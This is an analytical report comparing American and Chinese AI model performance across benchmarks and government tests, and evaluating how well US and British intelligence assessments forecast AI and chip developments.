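The simplest measure is the gap between American and Chinese models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. Stanford University's annual AI Index reported a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023 and 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

Those figures aren't in the same units. The first two are differences in test scores. The third comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 there, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. Arena scores have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage of one means very little. The difference itself is informative. If it is d, voters should prefer the higher-ranked model in a share of contests equal to

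1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For 39 points that is 56 percent, a real but modest preference.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, measures how many months Chinese models trail American ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and works out how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

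A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. This gap is a rough guide to China's position, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI also estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. If both figures are right, the frontier had sped up, and Chinese developers' lag could have fallen from seven months to four even if they got no closer in ability.

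The third approach counts what goes into AI, and the result depends on the input chosen. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an American model, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though it labels both estimates speculative. The AI Index counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, and put private American investment at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Private investment leaves out state money, which matters more in China. China is far ahead in patents, with 69.7 percent of the world's AI filings.

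Chips are harder to count because companies stockpile and smuggle them, and a count can also overstate how much computing capacity is usable. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China had built large amounts of computing capacity that developers struggle to use. Chinese AI chips often run on different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models.

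### From 2019 to 2024

Epoch AI's series begins in January 2023. The evidence for earlier years is thin, and there is no good figure for 2019. Model size gives a rough idea of the lag after that. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and Huawei announced a model with up to 200 billion parameters 11 months later. Huawei had trained its model on much less text, so 11 months probably understates the lag in ability.

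Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead. That estimate now looks too high for models alone, since a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and published its weights and a description of its training method. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models four months earlier but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

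Epoch AI's index rates R1 slightly less favorably, at about 139 points, between o1-mini (137, September 2024) and o1 (143, December 2024). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure R1's lag. R1 is four months behind if counted from o1-mini, the nearest American model below it, and one month behind if counted from o1, the nearest above. The blogger prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores, which gives a lag of about three months.

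The famous cost figure of $5.6 million came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it turned into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

This price for V3's final training run excluded earlier experiments, salaries, chip purchases and the extra training that produced R1. DeepSeek and its parent company reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost $1 billion at an assumed $20,000 each.

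Many investors compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. They had expected better models to need ever more of Nvidia's best chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company. The release surprised officials because export controls were supposed to keep China well behind, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call". The price was misleading, but R1 was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a fifth as much computation as training GPT-4, yet R1 scored far higher.

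American developers then widened their lead again. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, which is a lag of about eight months by Epoch AI's method.

### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests foreign and American models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Two months later CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

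CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. As the comparison here with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench) | 81% | 74% |
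| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 32% |

In mathematics and science, both models score close to the maximum, so those tests no longer separate them much. The programming test PortBench and the abstract puzzles aren't public, which makes them harder to train for. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, V4 Pro appeared level with American models that were only two months old.

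CAISI also combines its tests into one score, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. That is a much bigger difference than the 56 percent from Arena, where results depend on which answer voters like and not, as in CAISI's tests, on whether the model solved the problem.

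CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI rated it about equal to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking, it matched a model only four months old. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and outsiders can't check its secret tests. But it committed to its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it has published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

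### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In early tests, K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), at about a third of the cost per task. It also became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see).

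K3 did worse on other tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 got about 39 percent right on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models got close to 90. British and American government testers assessed K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

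Axios' headline therefore goes too far. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. On that evidence, K3 was roughly what one would have expected from China by then. K3 also fell in Artificial Analysis' world ranking from third in July to ninth by mid-September, after new American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

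Other Chinese developers kept releasing models. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, tracks the gap between US and Chinese models on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figures for May and June. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. That is a gap of 3 percent, although DeepSeek's model missed 14 percent more points than Anthropic's did. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. On Arena, K3 ranked 12th in early September, 18 points behind Fable 5, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site.

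The table collects the dated estimates.

| Date | Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Time to match GPT-3's size | 11 months | Developers' announcements |
| Late 2022 | Some experts' estimates | Three years or more | Chow |
| May 2023 | Major benchmarks | 17.5–31.6 percentage points | The Next Web |
| May 2024 | Epoch index | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | Epoch index, for R1 | 1–4 months | Epoch AI |
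| December 2025 | Epoch index | About 8 months | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Arena votes | 39 points | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | CAISI tests, for V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | LiveBench | 9% | ChinaTechNews |
| June 2026 | LiveBench | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
| June 2026 | CAISI tests, for GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Arena votes | 18 points | IT之家 |
| September 2026 | LiveBench | 3% | 凤凰网 |

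The gap in scores has narrowed fairly steadily. The lags in months fell sharply up to January 2025, rose during that year and then shortened a little, but they may not keep shortening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

### Where each side leads

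American models lead in hard mathematics, hacking, abstract puzzles and demanding software work, and they hold most of the top places in overall rankings. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, and K3 then beat it at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) conceded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Chinese developers are also good at small models. In August, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with only 27 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted.

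China's lead in price is less secure. In April the best Chinese open-weight models cost between a sixth and half as much as comparable closed models, but by mid-July GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per task and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, for nearly the same score. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month to early October, but OpenRouter's figures leave out the many customers of American companies who buy from them directly.

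### What the measures miss

A model can score well on a test because its developers trained it for that test, or because the questions leaked into its training data. Outsiders can't rule this out for K3, because NVIDIA's description of the model lists the size of its training data and the collection method as undisclosed. But K3 came second to Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), and training on leaked questions can't explain that result.

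Distillation, which US agencies allege is happening on a large scale, could also make scores overstate a model's ability. A student model may copy its teacher's answers to familiar kinds of question and do worse on unfamiliar ones. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results. K3's uneven scores are consistent with that explanation, but they would also be consistent with its developer having put more effort into coding than into hacking.

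Small score differences may reflect how evaluators ran the test. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a hacking benchmark in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 percent on the same benchmark in the joint British and American report two weeks later. That difference is as large as some of the gaps between countries in the rankings.

None of these series includes models that companies have not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch AI counts from the release, which put China about eight months behind at the end of 2025. Counting from the announcement would have put China 12 months behind. Chinese companies may also hold back finished models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between public models.

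## How well did the judgements match later events?

Of twelve statements in the US and British documents that later events could in principle test, six have come true and two have come partly true. Three are too vague to score, and one isn't due until 2030. None was plainly wrong. This record is weaker than it looks, because most sentences about foreign AI in these documents can't be checked, and several of the correct statements would have been hard to get wrong. The most serious failure was that no public US annual assessment had reported how close Chinese developers were to the frontier in language models before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

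In the table, a forecast counts as borne out if the analysts thought an event more likely than not and it happened, or less likely than not and it didn't. A statement about the present counts as borne out if outside evidence from about the same time supports it.

| Date | Wording | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Coats: adversaries "probably" would try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns | Borne out | Russian and pro-China AI content aimed at Americans in 2024 |
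| March 2023 | ODNI: China's share of world chip-making capacity to reach 18 percent in 2025 | Too vague to score | No definition of capacity; an industry forecast was almost a third |
| October 2023 | UK government: a slowdown in technical progress by 2025 "unlikely" | Borne out | Reasoning models brought large gains from September 2024 |
| October 2023 | UK government: open-source models overtaking commercial ones by 2025 "highly unlikely" | Borne out | DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 but didn't pass it |
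| October 2023 | UK government: full automation of hacking by 2025 "unlikely" | Borne out | People still directed the most automated known campaign |
| October 2023 | UK government: AI-made media "could" form a large share of online content by 2026 | Too vague to score | No probability and no definition of "large" |
| March 2024, repeated in 2025 | ODNI: Chinese firms "already world leaders" in image recognition | Borne out, for faces | First in four of eight US government test categories in January 2024 |
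| March 2024 | ODNI: trouble making "cutting-edge chips" in volume without EUV machines | Borne out | Chinese AI chips were still scarce in 2025 |
| March 2024 | ODNI: 40 percent of 28-nanometre chips made in China by 2025 | Partly borne out | 39.3 percent of capacity, but for a wider class of chips |
| March 2025 | ODNI: the same trouble with 7-nanometre chips | Partly borne out | Enough for millions of phones, too few for AI |
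| March 2025 | ODNI: the PLA "probably plans" to use LLMs for deception | Too vague to score | No date, and outsiders can't see the plan |
| March 2025 and 2026 | ODNI: China aims to displace the US as AI leader by 2030 | Not yet due | Four years remain |

### The British forecasts to 2025

The British analysts gave a slowdown a 25 to 35 percent chance. News reports in late 2024 suggested that one might have begun, because the leading laboratories were gaining less than they had expected from making models larger. But progress continued through models that used more computation on each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and o3, announced that December, did much better at mathematics and programming as a result.

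The forecast about open-source models was narrowly right, whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of the year. R1 scored about four points below o1 on Epoch AI's index, and at the end of 2025 the best Chinese models, most of them open-weight, were still behind o3.

Whether the hacking forecast held depends on what counts as "fully" automated. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that in laboratory tests, a program built on GPT-4 could automatically exploit 87 percent of a set of 15 known software flaws when given a description of each one. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real hacking campaign in which it estimated that its AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The campaign wasn't fully automated, but it came much closer than a reader of the 2023 paper might have expected.

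The table omits the NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. The forecast is probably true, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

### Face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best public test of one part of ODNI's claim about image recognition. In its one-to-many test, a program receives a photo of a face and searches a database of millions for the same person. In recent rounds, NIST has fixed the rate at which programs pick out the wrong person at three per thousand searches, then ranked them by how often they miss someone who is in the database.

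NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) explains why the results are hard to manipulate. Developers submit finished software, and NIST keeps most of the test photos private so that nobody can train on them. The main set had 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. Japan's NEC and America's Microsoft had the most accurate programs for searching police photos. They failed to put the right person among their top 50 suggestions in fewer than one search in a thousand.

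Chinese firms rose quickly after that. By August 2020, Chinese developers held seven of the top ten places in NIST's simpler one-to-one test, which checks whether two photos show the same person (*Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, from the trade publication Biometric Update). That count included the Beijing arm of Canon, a Japanese company. In April 2022, the Chinese firms SenseTime and CloudWalk held the top two places in the one-to-many test (Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*). In February 2023, they came first in six of eight categories, such as matching side views or photos taken at borders (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*).

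NIST updated its results on 22 January 2024, the day of the information cut-off for the 2024 threat assessment. This time NEC came first in four categories, and CloudWalk and SenseTime in two each, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. Firms that win half the categories against competitors from around the world can fairly be called world leaders, so ODNI was right about facial recognition. But CloudWalk had lost two categories to NEC within a year, and ODNI first published the claim just as the Chinese lead was shrinking.

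There was less evidence for the sentence when ODNI repeated it in March 2025. In NIST's results from the previous November, NEC still led four categories, and CloudWalk, SenseTime and Megvii were in the top dozen (Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard*). By February 2026 a program from the Kazakh company QazSmartVision had the fewest misses in several categories, though CloudWalk and Megvii were still in the top ten for border photos (Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*). That August the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said it had come first in most of the scenarios tested (SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026).

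Ranking first also came to mean less. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, told a NIST conference that the best programs' accuracy on police photos in the one-to-one test had hardly changed in three years. NIST's public ranking for that test sorted developers by only one of seven sets of photos, so a developer with the second-lowest average error appeared in fifth place. Klare thought that dozens of suppliers now offered top-tier accuracy. The talk came from ROC, an American supplier that competes with the top-ranked firms and so has a reason to play down the ranking. If the point is right, though, calling Chinese firms "world leaders" could remain accurate but become less informative each year.

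NIST's face tests use still photos, so they can't confirm what ODNI wrote about voice recognition, video analytics, mass surveillance or recognising anything other than faces.

### Older chips

In 2024 ODNI passed on a projection that China would make 40 percent of all 28-nanometre chips by 2025, "judging from the number of new factories" due to open. A year later ODNI reported that China had 39.3 percent of global capacity for older logic chips. The two figures are close, but the first is a share of 28-nanometre chip production and the second is a share of capacity for older logic chips.

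ODNI's projection covered one generation of chips, while the later figure covered logic chips of 28 nanometres "and up", which includes several older generations. OECD's *The chip landscape*, which uses data from September 2025, found that where chips are made differs by generation, so a country's share of the whole class is an unreliable guide to its share of any one generation. Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, published in May 2025, gave a much lower figure for 28 nanometres alone. It forecast that China's share would be 31% in 2027, nine points below what ODNI had projected for 2025. That forecast counts only foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, so it leaves out companies that make only their own.

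The projection was also about chips produced, and capacity is what factories could produce if they ran flat out. They don't. I-Connect007's *Mature Process Capacity to Grow 6% in 2025; Chinese Foundries Lead Expansion* gives a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the ten largest foundries would use just over 75 percent of their capacity for older chips in 2025. Suppose Chinese factories ran at 85 percent and everybody else's at 70 percent. With 39.3 percent of capacity, China would make

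(39.3 × 0.85) ÷ (39.3 × 0.85 + 60.7 × 0.70) ≈ 44 percent

of the chips. If Chinese factories ran at 65 percent and the others at 80, the answer would be about 34 percent. These rates are invented, but they are ordinary enough to show that the capacity figure can't settle whether the projection was right to within a few points.

Nobody doubts that China's share of capacity for these chips is growing. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China had nearly doubled its share in six years and would have about half by 2029, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). USTR (2024) published its findings while opening a trade case against China, so it had a motive to choose the most striking figures. ODNI's projection seems partly borne out.

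The 2023 edition forecast that China would have 18 percent of the world's chip-making capacity in 2025. Of the forecasts in the table, this one comes closest to being wrong. In June 2024 the industry association SEMI expected Chinese chip-makers to have almost a third of world capacity in 2025. If ODNI was counting the same thing, its forecast was far too low. But ODNI did not explain whether its 2019 starting point of 11 percent included memory chips or foreign-owned factories in China, and a narrower count would also give a lower figure for 2025.

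### Advanced chips

Both forecasts about advanced chips were conditional on China lacking EUV machines, and that condition has held so far. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip.

China did have the trouble producing chips that ODNI forecast in 2024. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Huawei's purchases from TSMC through shell companies, which the Pentagon reported that December, also suggest that Chinese factories could not supply enough. Both pieces of evidence come from the US government, which also made the forecast, and Kessler was defending the controls he administered.

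The 2025 wording is harder to defend because it covered the 7-nanometre chips China was already making. Huawei has sold tens of millions of phones with Chinese-made chips of roughly that generation, and it is odd to describe that as a failure to reach high volume. The forecast is therefore doubtful for phone chips, which ODNI mentioned in the same sentence, but it was right about AI chips of that generation, which China had too few of.

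"Will face challenges" is also vague enough to fit very different outcomes. It would have been true if Chinese factories had made 20,000 AI chips in 2025, or if they had made two million with a lot of waste. A forecast such as "China will make fewer than 500,000 AI chips in 2025" would have given export officials something to plan with, but it would also have had a real chance of being wrong.

### A Brier score for "probably"

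Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single event it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and one is the worst possible. Somebody who always answers "50 percent" gets 0.25 every time, so a forecaster needs an average below 0.25 to beat a coin.

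Coats's forecast about deepfakes is a suitable example because it concerns AI, uses a term from the probability scale and has a known outcome. On that scale, "probably" means 55 to 80 percent, with a midpoint of 67.5 percent.

| Probability behind "probably" | Score if adversaries tried | Score if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Foreign actors did try to use AI to influence American politics, as forecast. In 2024, ODNI described AI-made news anchors in pro-China campaigns about American politics, and its officials told reporters that September that Russia had produced more AI content about the US election than any other country. The forecast's Brier score is therefore somewhere between 0.04, which is very good, and 0.20, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. People outside the agencies can't calculate the exact score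 because the analysts expressed the likelihood in words rather than as a number.

A worse problem with the right-hand column is that its scores for "did not" could never have applied, because the forecast had no deadline. If adversaries had made no deepfakes by 2024, the analysts could have replied that they still might in 2025. The forecast was also easy, since Russia was already running influence campaigns and the software was free. A forecaster who had said 95 percent would have scored 0.0025.

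The AI passages in the ATA contain only a handful of "probably" forecasts, too few to show what probability the analysts meant by the word. Even ten would be too few. Suppose seven of the ten came true. If "probably" meant 55 percent, the chance of exactly seven successes would be about 17 percent. If it meant 80 percent, the chance would be about 20 percent. The result fits both meanings almost equally well, and it would take dozens of forecasts to tell them apart.

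British wording does better here because its ranges are narrower. Taking the midpoints for the three British forecasts in the table that gave a probability (30, 15 and 30 percent), the average score is

(0.30² + 0.15² + 0.30²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.07.

Using the ends of the ranges instead gives an average score between about 0.05 and 0.10, so the forecasts did better than a coin flip at either end. But all three forecasts were against a dramatic change, and none of those changes happened. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and gave each change a zero percent chance would have got a perfect score of zero.

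The judgement about the PLA's plans for LLMs cannot be scored. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents about a system that used AI to run fake online personas. The documents came from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state, which denied the account. Even if they are genuine, they show only that a contractor had such a system, not that the PLA had planned one by March 2025.

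### What the assessments left out before DeepSeek

No ATA published before January 2025 included a judgement of how close Chinese developers were to the frontier in large language models, nor did the British papers of October 2023 and January 2024. The heads of MI6 and the NSA spoke in 2023 about who was ahead in AI, but neither remark was about language models in particular.

In the 2024 edition, ODNI published nothing about how good Chinese generative AI models were, although there was an obvious place for such a judgement. It discussed China and generative AI together twice, once in connection with propaganda and once when it reported that Chinese researchers had called generative AI "revolutionary" for drug discovery. Its analysts were therefore following what China did with the technology.

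By the cut-off of 22 January 2024, Alibaba and DeepSeek had both published large open-weight models that outside developers could test. None of them matched GPT-4, which was then ten months old, so an assessment that called China level with the United States in early 2024 would have been wrong. An accurate sentence would have been something like "Chinese developers are probably about a year behind the best American models". That would have been new information for anyone who still believed the early estimates of a gap of three years or more.

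The gap then shrank quickly, almost entirely between two editions. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced the idea, and released V3 in late December. An annual report couldn't have caught this, so the lack of a specific warning is excusable. ODNI had no such excuse for the 2025 edition, which had a cut-off 57 days after R1's release. By then the subject had been on front pages around the world, but ODNI still reported only that China had a large number of models. In December 2025, eleven months after R1, the Pentagon reported that Chinese models had narrowed the gap in 2024.

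### Is a threat assessment supposed to forecast products?

A defender of the agencies could reply that R1 was a commercial product, that Congress asked for a report on threats, and that agencies would waste their time predicting software releases that companies announce anyway. R1 also surprised American AI companies, whose business depends on knowing their competitors. This seems right as an answer to the complaint that nobody predicted R1. Forecasting that model, at that price, in that month would have required remarkable luck or a source inside DeepSeek, and an agency with such a source wouldn't have disclosed it publicly.

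The agencies wrote about commercial products when they thought the United States might come to depend on them. In 2023 ODNI forecast that Chinese firms would control 65 percent of the lithium-ion battery market by 2025 and that China's share of solar panel manufacturing would rise from over 80 percent to more than 95 percent. It also expected China's commercial space companies to become major global competitors by 2030. The 28-nanometre projection was a similar forecast. Threat assessments that cover solar panels could also cover language models, particularly as ODNI wrote in 2024 that generative AI could strengthen a country's "broader strategic competitiveness".

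The reply also conflates forecasting with assessing current capabilities. The agencies could have written in early 2024 that Chinese models were about a year behind without foreseeing R1. Analysts routinely describe the current state of foreign missiles without predicting the date of the next test, and readers who know that state are less surprised when the test comes. The omission was therefore real, though smaller than critics who blame the agencies for missing DeepSeek might think.

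### Accurate and informative

The judgement that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 is the clearest example of an accurate statement that told readers almost nothing. China had published the goal in 2017, so the judgement was very unlikely to be wrong or to change anyone's mind.

Information theory offers a way to measure this. If a reader thinks a statement has probability p of being true and then learns that it is, the reader gains

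−log₂(p) bits,

where one bit is what the result of a fair coin toss provides. Somebody who knew about the Chinese plan might have been 98 percent sure of the 2030 aim already. Confirmation would be worth about 0.03 bits. Now take a reader in early 2024 who had no idea how far behind Chinese language models were and gave equal chances to five answers, from "under six months" to "more than three and a half years". Learning the right answer would be worth about 2.3 bits, or roughly 80 times as much. The probabilities are made up, and the sum assumes that the reader trusts the source completely, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

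A specific assessment is more useful than a vague one only if it is correct. A statement in early 2024 that "Chinese developers are three years behind" would have been specific, but it would have misled Congress. Analysts who can't show their evidence in public have some reason to prefer vaguer wording, which is less likely to be proved wrong.

The preference shows in other subjects too. A largely favourable review in The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 edition's analysis of the cyber landscape but said that it "hedges on the most pressing threats", including current cyber operations and the most likely crisis over Taiwan. In the passage on AI, ODNI instead avoided risk by leaving out the size of the gap.

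By contrast, ODNI gave a number, a product and a year in its 28-nanometre projection. On the strictest reading, it may have missed by nine percentage points or more. But an official who planned around 40 percent when the truth was nearer 30 would still have known that China was becoming one of the world's main suppliers of the chips in American cars and appliances.

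## Why might the public assessments say little or lag behind events?

ODNI has never explained why its public assessments leave out the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. The two that best fit the record are that Congress asks ODNI to describe threats, not to compare rivals with the United States, and that 18 agencies have to agree on the wording although AI progress has no accepted measure. The yearly schedule and the reuse of old sentences explain much of the delay. Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because anyone can test many of the best Chinese models. Weak technical expertise probably contributes, but the evidence is indirect. Political pressure may explain some omissions, but the assessments have omitted the size of the gap under three administrations.

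### Secrecy

A published judgement can expose a source even if the evidence behind it is withheld. If ODNI wrote that an unreleased Chinese model had failed its tests, the developer would start looking for whoever told the Americans. The need to protect sources is therefore a good explanation for silence about unreleased models, the output of Chinese chip factories and what Chinese leaders say in private.

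Secrecy is a poor explanation for silence about models that anyone can download. Testing DeepSeek's models on mathematics requires no secret sources, and CAISI has published results from such tests. The agencies may not want to reveal how little they know, but a phrase such as "probably about a year behind" would reveal almost nothing.

Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel in an AI world* (2024) described a report that urged the government to build more links with advanced AI developers. If the most useful information comes from companies and public tests, analysts who rely mainly on secret material may learn about progress late.

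### Agreement among 18 agencies

Officials have been more specific when fewer agencies had to agree. The NSA's director said in 2023 that the United States was ahead in AI. The Pentagon wrote in 2025 that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap, and three agencies named six Chinese developers in September 2026. The ATA contains nothing equivalent to the Pentagon's or the three agencies' statements, and ODNI didn't rank the United States and China until 2026. Joint drafting may remove detail, but the Pentagon's report and the three agencies' advisory also had more room to discuss AI.

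Joint drafting hasn't stopped ODNI from publishing figures for missiles, batteries and older chips, which analysts can count. For AI, the agencies would first have to agree on what to count, and in 2026 different measures put China anywhere from slightly to far behind. One agency might prefer test scores, another the supply of chips and a third military use, but all of them can accept "most capable competitor" without agreeing on a measure. This would explain why ODNI doesn't give similar figures for AI, but it is an inference, since no drafts are public.

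Lack of space makes the problem worse. CSIS's *Lessons from The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, about the 2022 edition, pointed out that a report meant to be comprehensive encourages its writers to mention many subjects in passing. Some readers value that breadth. In CSIS's *The 2023 Edition of the Annual Threat Assessment*, Anthony Cordesman called the assessment the best official American summary of the threats facing the free world, and thought it less simplistic than the White House's strategy documents.

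### A yearly report with reused sentences

The assessments' focus on the coming year can't explain why they don't state how far behind Chinese models are, because that is a question about the present.

The yearly schedule is a better explanation for delay. The 2022 edition came out six weeks after its information cut-off. With that gap, an edition's contents are more than 13 months old just before the next one comes out, and about seven months old on average over the year. Chinese models lagged behind American ones by roughly the same amount, on average, from 2023 to 2025.

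Events can overtake an assessment between writing and release, as happened in 2022. ODNI's *2022 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) is dated 7 February, the legal deadline that year, but came out on 8 March, after Russia had invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The agencies had seen the invasion coming, and CSIS noted that members of both parties praised them for it at the hearing. An outdated public text therefore doesn't show that the analysts were out of date. The same could be true of the editions before and after DeepSeek's R1.

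Reusing sentences adds to the delay. Keeping a sentence that 18 agencies have already accepted takes less work than negotiating a new one. This would explain why ODNI repeated its claim about Chinese leadership in image recognition in 2025, after Chinese firms had lost ground in face recognition tests. It can't explain why the 2026 edition still left out the gap, because ODNI rewrote its passages on AI for that edition.

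### Threats without weaknesses

ODNI wrote in the foreword to the 2022 assessment, as quoted by the security news site HSToday, that the report "notably excludes assessments of U.S. adversaries' vulnerabilities". Readers need to know about those vulnerabilities and about American strengths to judge how far ahead the United States is.

Leaving out weaknesses can make a rival look stronger even if every sentence is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that China will catch up in AI by 2030. Four facts favour China, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. Four others, such as a shortage of chips, each divide the odds by 1.5. Somebody who learns all eight facts ends up back at 50 percent. Somebody who learns only the favourable ones arrives at odds of

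1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to 1,

or about 84 percent. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is not. A reader who knows about the exclusion can lower the estimate, though the text doesn't show by how much.

ODNI hasn't applied the exclusion strictly. It has described China's trouble with advanced chips, and in 2025 it wrote that China faced "daunting" domestic problems, including corruption, an unbalanced population and a weak economy, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S.* It has also compared the two countries directly, for example by counting their supercomputers in 2023. The focus on threats discourages such comparisons but doesn't rule them out.

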